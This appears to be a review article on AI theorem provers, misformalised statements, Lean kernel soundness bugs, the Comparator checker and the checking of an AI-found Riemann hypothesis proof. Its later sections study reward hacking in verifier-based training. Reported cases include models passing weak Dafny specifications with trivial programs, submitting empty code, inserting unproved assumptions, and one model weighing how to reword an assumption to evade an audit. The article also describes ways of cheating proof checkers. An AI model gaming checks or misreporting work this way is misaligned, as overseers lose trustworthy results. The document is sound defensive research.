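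People strengthened the statement of Problem 728 before a prover settled it. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers for which a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. In the *Formal Conjectures* version, a and b had to exceed εn for a given constant ε, and the question was whether the gap could exceed C log n. For ε below 1, setting a = b = n trivially shows that it can, because both products are then n! · n! and the gap is n, which exceeds C log n once n is large.

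According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle had proved one reading of the problem in Lean, working from an informal argument by the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the website's forum considered this a partial result and agreed on which version would count as the problem. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.

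The new theorem states that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < ½, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n, and the gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The upper limit on a and b rules out the trivial choice a = b = n.

Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". Part of it asks whether a set A of whole numbers, for which the sums of two members have positive density, can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers up to N that belong to it. This fraction may not approach a limit. For the set of numbers with an odd number of digits, it keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11, so the set has a lower density of 1/11 and an upper density of 10/11, but no exact density.

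Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the AI agent AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density reading remains open. None of the three readings obviously implies another, because changing the meaning of "density" changes both the theorem's hypothesis and its conclusion.

AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures* and settled nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, these nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. For their own benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Bloom chose one reading of each ambiguous problem in advance, usually the hardest.

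### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching unbounded speed in finite time. The official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

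| Claim | In unbounded space | In a repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth. | A | B |
| Some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to breakdown. | C | D |

C is not the negation of A. If A is false, C is true, because the outside force in C may be zero. But A and C can both be true if solutions break down only when the outside force is nonzero. The same holds for B and D.

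In September 2026, a system of AI agents run by OpenAI proved C and D. OpenAI had given A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. In the agents' example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region. As time approaches 1, the fluid's speed grows without bound while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. Without the force, this fluid would remain at rest, so the theorem does not decide A or B.

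The formal statement was written before the proof, so the agents could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the accompanying Lean proof uses the collection's own statement of the problem, changing only technical matters such as imports and notation. Two other major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, were also confirmed against statements already in the collection.

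Opinions differ on whether the result answers the question that mathematicians cared about. Scientific American reported it as the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. Two weeks later in the same magazine, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* judged the proof apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Specialists' earlier descriptions of the problem support this objection. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes on a June lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano, summarises the question as whether smooth starting data always lead to smooth solutions, without mentioning a force.

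However, the force in the theorem stays smooth while the speed grows without bound. Raj explains in *What is Navier-Stokes, the 90-year-old maths problem OpenAI says it solved?* that this happens because several terms in the equations become very large but cancel, so the force doesn't put the infinite speed in by hand. The result also doesn't rely on a boundary, such as the wall of a cylinder, as some earlier work on singularities did. Quanta Magazine notes that the prize problem concerns space that extends indefinitely in all directions. Researchers were already studying forced flows, and Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns with less smooth forces.

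The theorem therefore fully satisfies the official statement. Fefferman's text explicitly allows a force, so "loophole" is misleading if it suggests that the agents misread the problem. But the question in Gómez-Serrano's lecture is whether a fluid can break down without an external force, and the proof of C and D does not answer it.

### Provers as auditors of statements

When a prover quickly settles a problem that has been open for decades, the statement it was given may be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 open conjectures contain a mistake that makes them easy. If a prover settles 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the other 950, then 80% of its results concern faulty statements, so the statements it settles are the ones that most need checking.

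In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The agent worked in ordinary mathematical language instead of Lean. Human graders could classify 200 of its candidate solutions as correct or incorrect, and found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50, or 79% of the technically correct solutions, solved a misread or misstated problem.

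Most of these mismatches arose because the agent did not know the conventions on Bloom's website and chose another valid meaning for a technical term. A formal statement would have specified one meaning, though not necessarily the right one. Other errors were in the sources. Bloom's website accurately copied Problem 75 from a paper by Erdős, but the paper had left out a limit on the number of vertices in a graph. The agent correctly solved the problem as printed.

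*Formal Conjectures* deliberately uses this effect. Its maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind prover, on the statements and their negations, and on new submissions before accepting them. Human reviewers then inspect what it proves or disproves, and mostly find misformalisations. Trying both directions matters because a mistake can make a statement trivially true or trivially false. Simple special cases also help, because if a prover refutes a case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

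AlphaProof exposed a misstatement in a draft of Problem 918, which concerns infinite graphs. The infinite sizes ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are in increasing order, and ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. The draft asked for a graph that needs ℵ₂ colours, although every part of it with ℵ₁ vertices needs exactly ℵ₀. No such graph exists. If a part with ℵ₁ vertices is coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of the vertices. No two of these are neighbours, because they share a colour, so they form a part with ℵ₁ vertices that needs only one colour. The maintainers fixed the statement by changing "exactly ℵ₀" to "at most ℵ₀", the wording in one of the two original papers.

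Questions that ask for a value need extra care, because the solver supplies part of the statement. In an early format, a problem could read (1/2) · 2 = ?, and Lean would infer the type of number partly from the answer. The rational number 1 was correct, but so was the natural number 0, because 1/2 rounds down to 0 in the natural numbers. The collection now fixes the type of the answer in advance, but the answer can still be uninformative. If a problem asks for the smallest n with some property, a solver could define its answer as "the smallest n with that property" and prove it correct by showing that at least one such n exists, so a person has to judge whether the answer is informative.

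When a prover neither proves nor disproves a statement, we learn little about whether the theorem was stated correctly. AlphaProof produced no disproofs in any of its runs on the 100 audited statements, even though four of them could not be proved as written. Seven more were unfaithful but at least as hard as the originals, so an easy proof would not have revealed the errors.

Finding such mistakes requires comparing the formal text with its source, and language models can do part of this work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems. It caught 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a human expert would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real mismatch.

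## Can a false theorem get past the proof checker?

Someone who relies on a computer-checked theorem assumes that the formal statement means what it appears to mean and that the checker accepts only valid proofs. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, since a misformalised theorem may still have a sound proof, and a bug in the checker can let through a "proof" of a false statement that was formalised correctly.

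Sound proofs of the wrong statement also occur in research papers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, the code in around 38 of these cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more.

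### What acceptance depends on

In Lean, a proof is an expression, like one in a program, and the theorem's statement is the *type* that the expression must have. For example, a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B is a proof of "A implies B". People and AI systems usually write short commands called *tactics*, which generate the full expression. The kernel then works out the expression's type and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. A mistake in a tactic therefore can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, as long as the kernel is correct.

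Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets someone prove it anyway. Since `False` implies every statement, one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem.

The kernel is only part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what people think it means. Axioms are another part, because the kernel accepts them without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks a member of any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` allows related objects to count as equal. An author can declare more axioms, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. The placeholder `sorry`, which lets an unfinished file compile, also works by adding an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.

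A Lean file can also run programs while Lean compiles it. Authors use this to write their own tactics, but a malicious file could use it to interfere with the check or delete the user's files. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he therefore tried to compile them in a *sandbox*, which limits what a program can change. His machine ran out of memory, so he compiled the code on a larger one that Anthropic lent him.

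A proof that uses `native_decide` adds the compiler to the trusted base, because this tactic runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between a text-handling function's logical definition and its compiled version, which the security company found while trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. In an extreme case, the logical definition gave an empty piece of text and the compiled version gave a non-empty one. Lean could then prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

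The kernel had worked correctly. The proof relied on an axiom, added by `native_decide`, that the compiled answer was right. `#print axioms` listed this axiom alongside the three standard ones, so anyone who ran the command could see that the proof depended on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch after five days.

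### How Comparator checks an untrusted proof

Lean's developers maintain a tool called Comparator for checking proofs whose author may be trying to cheat. It takes as input a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted submission. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator in their benchmark of Erdős conjectures and explain how their setup blocks six kinds of cheating.

The AI works in a *container*, an isolated computing environment with its own copies of Lean, the mathematical library and the statement. It could tamper with any of these, but only its Lean source leaves the container. Comparator runs in a second container with a clean copy of Lean.

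Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately. Code in the submission might be written to change the verdict during compilation, so Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox with very limited permission to write files and computes the verdict outside the sandbox.

Comparator requires the submitted theorem to be identical to the trusted statement, which stops an AI from proving something that only looks similar. It also requires every definition that the statement depends on to be identical. Otherwise, a submission could redefine "prime" to mean "equal to 2", which could make a conjecture about primes trivial without changing its wording.

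It then checks that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. This rejects a submission that declares its own axiom, contains `sorry` or uses `native_decide`, so the Fermat "proof" would fail here.

Finally, Comparator sends the whole submission through the kernel again. A submission can switch off the kernel during its own compilation, or add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. Neither trick helps, because Comparator ignores the result of that compilation.

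What remains trusted is the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The person who supplies the trusted statement is still responsible for what it means.

### Soundness bugs in 2026

AI systems helped people find several kernel bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting the bug required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

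A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. For example, every natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. For some nested definitions, the kernel discarded part of the definition without checking it, so it missed errors in that part. Lean normally catches such errors before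 they reach the kernel, but the code in Kumar's proof sent the definition to the kernel directly.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this bug could be exploited even through Comparator. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did not have the bug. But the Collatz "disproof" also passed a version of nanoda that was only a week out of date, because of an unrelated bug in that version.

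Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Lean exploit to a small proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July, and the developers proposed a fix an hour later. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote in a postmortem that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted the same expression that Lean's kernel never inspected (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

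People found more bugs as they examined the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and two of those five affected people who used Comparator without another checker.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) followed on 21 August with further fixes. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by computation, which sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. The kernel stored positive results and derived A = C from A = B and B = C. It could therefore reject A = C at first and accept it later, depending on which comparisons it had made in between. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from it.

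| Fault | What accepted the false proof | What caught it, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel: missing check found by Hulin | Lean's kernel, with malicious code in the same process | Comparator |
| Kernel: nested inductive types | Lean's kernel and the older nanoda | Updated nanoda |
| Kernel: stored answers about equality | Lean's kernel | nanoda |
| Kernel: test for whether an expression is a statement | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean, another checker |
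| Runtime: memory corruption | Lean's kernel | nanoda |
| Compiler: conflicting text function | Lean's kernel, with an extra axiom | The list of axioms |

These cases support using several checkers, but they also show that separate programs can have the same weakness. nanoda shared the faulty test for statements, and lean4lean shared the bug in nested inductive types because its developer had ported that part from Lean's kernel.

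Other proof assistants have similar problems. In Rocq, Stérin found seven proofs of `False` with Claude Opus 4.6.

In all these cases, people were looking for bugs or wanted to demonstrate them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to. Breitner works on Lean's checkers, so this is useful evidence that such behaviour was not common by December 2026. It is weaker evidence about what a prover would do under strong pressure to settle a conjecture it cannot prove legitimately.

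Kumar's "disproof" was also easy to expose. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick, as could Claude, and that Kumar used the proof to publicise a company whose product relies on a verified checker. The essay predicts, however, that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

### Checkers with their own proofs

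Lean's developers responded partly by adding checkers that have been proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which is written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which all the accepted definitions and theorems hold. `False` holds in no structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm like those found in July and August. The extra assurance does not make con-leche slower. It executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Lean's mathematical library.

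The guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a soundness bug in that kernel could undermine the guarantee, but only if con-leche's proof relied on the bug. The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into a program or the runtime that executes it.

A second checker, con-ron, guards against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation refines the original algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's, so a false proof is unlikely to pass both checkers. Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes these two checkers along with nanoda and lean4lean. A single command runs all four, together with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

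### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A much larger test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the *zeta function* ζ, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

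A long proof does not make a theorem's statement harder to read. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Under this statement, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½.

Three details in this statement could have hidden a mistake. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) correctly begins at −2. The real part of s is a real number, so 1/2 means a half and does not round down to 0. ζ has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean must assign one, and the condition s ≠ 1 keeps that junk value from affecting the hypothesis.

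Other famous theorems are much harder to state in Lean. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence because a list that left out a group would make the theorem false, but it would not expose a definition so broad that it admitted groups that do not belong on the list.

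For the Riemann hypothesis, people could concentrate on the proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as they arrived on the first day. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered its definitions. The proof depended only on the three standard axioms.

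The axiom check mattered because the proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still contained the compiler fault behind the Fermat "proof". Exploiting that fault would have added a fourth axiom.

Sutherland also converted the proof into an *inert export*, a 62-gigabyte file containing definitions, statements and proofs as plain data. A checker can read this file without running any code from the original proof. The checker nanoda accepted the export in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over 3 minutes. The official kernel and lean4lean checked Lean's compiled files instead and accepted all of them, so the result did not depend on the export tool alone.

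In five files, lean4lean reached its default limit on the number of computation steps. It accepted the files after Sutherland raised the limit. The released versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process one type definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export. The community had written a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and the comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. con-ron and several checkers from outside contributors had also accepted the proof.

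Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. This overlap would be worrying if con-leche or Sutherland's record were the only evidence, but nanoda has a different author, and many other people reproduced the export.

A much shorter version of the proof appeared on 25 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short version passed Comparator with all six kernels, including the released versions of con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein's computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with it. The short version rewrites the same argument, so it is not an independent proof, but it makes it even less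 likely that the original passed because of some accident in its enormous code.

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not explain why. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims, but it still relies on the Lean code for those claims.

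## What do models learn when passing the verifier earns the reward?

Once a checker reliably rejects bad proofs, developers can also use it to train models. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually comes from unit tests, and the model's code can pass them but fail on other inputs. A verifier such as Dafny removes that weakness by covering every input.

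The reward is only as reliable as the specification. If a postcondition is too weak, a useless program can satisfy it, and the verifier correctly accepts that program. Training then rewards the program, so the model becomes more likely to write useless programs.

### How weak specifications dominate training

A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write several programs for the same task. If program i earns reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

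Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one program out of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

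Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that if each program passes with probability p, a group of K programs has mixed results with probability 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose an untrained model's programs pass 1% of the time on a task with a faithful specification and 30% of the time on a task with a weak one. In groups of eight, the faithful task gives mixed results 8% of the time and the weak task 94% of the time, so the model learns from the weak task about twelve times as often. Among passing programs, training here favors the ones the model generates most readily.

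### Specification hacking in Dafny

Tan's experiments for an MIT master's thesis show this happening. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on 618 programming tasks and tested it on another 265. Each prompt contained a problem in English, a Dafny specification and a method whose body the model had to write. The tasks came from the vericoding benchmark, a 2025 collection of specifications for which models must write verified code.

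A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the precondition or postcondition, used `assume false`, or switched off verification, so the model had to work with the specifications as given.

Its average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752, but on the test tasks it had fallen to 0.539, which suggests overfitting. The thesis's abstract gives the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these are not the percentages of programs that verified, because programs that only built also earned some reward. An average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% verified. The starting average of 0.022 could have come from 22% of programs building and none verifying.

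Tan then looked at the programs logged for five of the test tasks. One task was about packing cowbells. Without its precondition, the specification and the model's solution were:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{ result := 0; }
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 verifies.

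Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that computed a·b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model called the helper and returned its value. Tan counts this as specification hacking too. The objection is that the model earned full reward without working out the calculation. But the program is correct if the helper is, and someone who needed the area could use it, whereas the cowbell program is useless to everyone.

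During training, the code the model added became much shorter, often a single assignment or a call to a helper. For each of the five tasks, successive versions of the model also produced increasingly similar text. Tan concludes that the model had settled on a few short templates. But short programs can be correct when a task is easy, and five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from hacking.

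Partial credit may also have contributed. Tan found that the model also drifted towards templates that built but did not verify. Such programs can account for less than 0.05 of the best average reward, but they may have mattered more at the start, when almost no programs verified.

### Training on better specifications

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark on how faithful the specification was, how much of the solution it revealed and how hard the task was. 1,149 tasks passed the filter. Because the filter also removed easy tasks, this does not mean that half of the specifications were bad.

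The same kind of training was much less successful on the filtered tasks. The average test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. Harder tasks and a new output format also affected these numbers, so the drop from 0.581 does not measure hacking alone. The results do illustrate a trade-off that Tan describes, in which removing weak specifications makes the reward more meaningful but also rarer, so the model has less to learn from.

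A third experiment used a larger, 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts per task. After each failure, the model received Dafny's error messages. The share of test tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract compares this with 9.7% for the previous experiment, but that figure is the average reward for single attempts by a smaller model.

The larger model mostly learned to produce code in the right form. Badly formatted answers fell from about 70% of attempts to 1–2%, and the share of attempts that built rose from about 5% to 67%. The share that verified rose only from 1–2% to about 10%. The model also rarely used the error messages well. In the logged test runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. In the training logs, the model followed a failed first attempt with empty or nearly empty replacements just over half the time.

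### When the model writes the specification

Some training tasks ask the model to write the specification as well as the program. The model can then pass by writing a looser specification that accepts more programs, instead of having to find a program that satisfies a fixed one.

| Shortcut | Why the verifier accepts it |
|---|---|
| `ensures true` | Every output satisfies the postcondition. |
| `requires false` | No input satisfies the precondition, so the contract is vacuous. |
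| `assume` followed by a claim | The verifier takes the claim as given instead of proving it. |
| Altered code | The verifier checks the new program, not the one the user supplied. |

Proof assistants have an equivalent of the third shortcut. Stanford's launch page for VeriBench, a benchmark for translating Python into Lean, shows a file that compiles and passes a few tests even though its theorem about addition has only `sorry` for a proof.

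Less extreme weakening is harder to notice. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) cites two studies as evidence that it happens in practice. In one of them, *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che et al., 2025), Claude 4 wrote detailed specifications for programming problems. These generally did not pass the verifier, so Zeng and colleagues knowingly added weaker versions that pass but leave out part of the task. This shows that weak specifications are easier to verify, but not how often a model would choose one to earn a reward.

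Zeng and colleagues also test whether the specification determines the program's output. For a program that returns the larger of a and b, the postcondition "the result is at least a" fails this test because it also permits numbers larger than both. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% of an older set of simple problems but none in VeriEquivBench, even with four tries at each. Experts also write faulty specifications. An earlier analysis found that 10% of the specifications in one expert-written Dafny set were wrong, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

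### Rewarding specifications that rule things out

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for writing specifications that exclude wrong behaviour. The model receives a working Dafny program and adds a specification and any annotations needed for the proof. Beforehand, the system runs the program on sample inputs and has a language model replace each output with a plausible wrong one. A good specification should reject the altered input-output pairs, which the paper calls *spectests*.

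One example program returns the largest item in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Three spectests pair the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3, and a fourth pairs the empty list with 99. If a specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every item, it rejects only the 3. Also requiring the result to be in the list excludes 14 and 100. The answer 99 still passes, because the specification sets no requirement for the empty list.

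SpecRL gives a submission 0.05 if it contains readable Dafny code, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. It multiplies the remaining 0.50 by the fraction of spectests that the specification rejects. With these weights alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while an informative specification that compiles but fails to verify would earn 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives zero to trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, and to any submission that contains an `assume` statement or changes the program.

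Huang and colleagues compare this with a reward that gives full marks to any specification at least as strong as a reference. In one example, a program reports whether a name appears in a list. The reference requires only that the name be in the list if the answer is "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would satisfy it. A model trained on the reference-based reward wrote a specification that also required a "yes" if the name was the first item in the list. A stronger specification would have earned no more reward. This one rejected five of the eight spectests. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification that required a "yes" if the name was anywhere in the list, and it rejected all eight.

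The overall gains were smaller. The largest SpecRL model produced at least one verified answer in eight tries for 16.8% of 232 longer programs not used in training, up from 11.2% before reinforcement learning. The share of spectests rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%.

An ablation on a smaller model shows why the reward needs both parts. Without the spectests, the rejection rate for single answers fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but fewer answers verified than before reinforcement learning, because the model wrote demanding specifications that it could not prove. The ablation did not test the zero-reward rules.

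Spectests treat the existing program as correct, so if the program has a bug, SpecRL rewards a specification that describes the bug accurately.

### Auditing the contract and the proof

Ma and colleagues keep the specification fixed. The model either adds proof annotations to code that is already correct or writes the code and its proof together. Their reward counts *proof obligations*, the separate claims that a verifier must establish, such as "this array index is in range". The list of obligations is the same for every attempt at a task, so a model cannot raise its score by adding trivial claims and proving them. An automatic audit then compares the submitted contract with the original and checks for unproved assumptions.

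| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the contract intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered contract, whether or not the program verifies | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| A claim assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

In one test run, the model had to prove that a program correctly removes the odd numbers from an array. After two failures, it submitted an essentially empty program. The verifier reported success because nothing was left to prove, but the audit found that the contract was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. On the next attempt, the model restored the original program and proved it correct.

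Another task had a contract that no program could satisfy. The model detected this and added an unproved assumption, which the verifier accepted and the audit rejected. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, failed the audit, depending on model size. Some of these failures were clumsy edits, such as rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop when the task was only to add annotations. The rate fell during training for every model and was close to zero for the largest, which is good evidence that it stopped using shortcuts the audit detects. The audit would miss any shortcut that isn't on its list of forbidden constructs.

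The table gives the percentage of DafnyBench test tasks that the largest model solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Adding annotations to correct code | Writing code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass/fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reward based on proof obligations | 76.7 | 93.5 |

For each method, Ma and colleagues report the model version that scored best on the test tasks, which makes the trained models look somewhat better than they are. The large gap on code generation suggests that partial credit for proofs helps when complete proofs are rare. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the audit, because the pass/fail reward also required a sound proof.

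The audit protects a contract from tampering but cannot improve it. Tan's cowbell program leaves its contract intact and verifies fully against it, so it would also receive the highest score under this system.

### How often agents write the intended specification

Even without an incentive to cheat, a model may write a specification that differs from what was intended. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. An AI agent reads each problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Hidden examples then test whether the specification accepts and rejects the right things.

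An example is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted array, or returns −1 if the number is absent.

| Example | Correct verdict | A faulty specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept | Forbids repeated numbers in the array | Too weak: the program may do anything when numbers repeat. |
| Invalid input | Reject | Does not require a sorted array | Too strong: the program must also handle unsorted arrays. |
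| Correct output | Accept | Does not allow −1 | Too strong: correct programs fail. |
| Wrong output | Reject | Allows any position of the number | Too weak: a program may return a later position. |

Many of the examples come from *hacks*, in which competitors submit inputs meant to break a rival's solution. Codeforces judges whether the input is valid and whether the rival's output is correct, so a hack can supply any of the four kinds of example. Verus specifications are not ordinary executable code, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that translates them into Rust and ran the translations on the examples that Verus could not settle by proof.

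A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every example, and problems averaged more than 200 examples each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, but many of their specifications did not compile, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus. Passing all the examples does not prove that a specification is right, so the true rates may be lower. Newer models have replaced the strongest of those tested.

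Including examples that a specification should reject lowered scores considerably. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the test had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. So on almost a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted all of these but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output.

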